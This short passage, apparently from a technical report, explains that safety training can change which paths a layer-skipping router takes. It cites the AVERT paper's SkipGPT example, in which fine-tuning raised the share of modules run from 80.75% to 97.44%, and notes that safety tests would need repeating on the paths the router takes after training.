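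Safety training can also change the paths a router chooses, because the router reads hidden states that the training alters. The AVERT paper gives an example from SkipGPT, another layer-skipping system, in which developers train the router first and then freeze it while they fine-tune the rest of the model. Fine-tuning raised the share of modules that SkipGPT ran from 80.75% to 97.44%, which removed most of the compute saving. Safety training would not necessarily push a router in the same direction, so developers would need to check which paths the router takes after training and repeat their safety tests on those.
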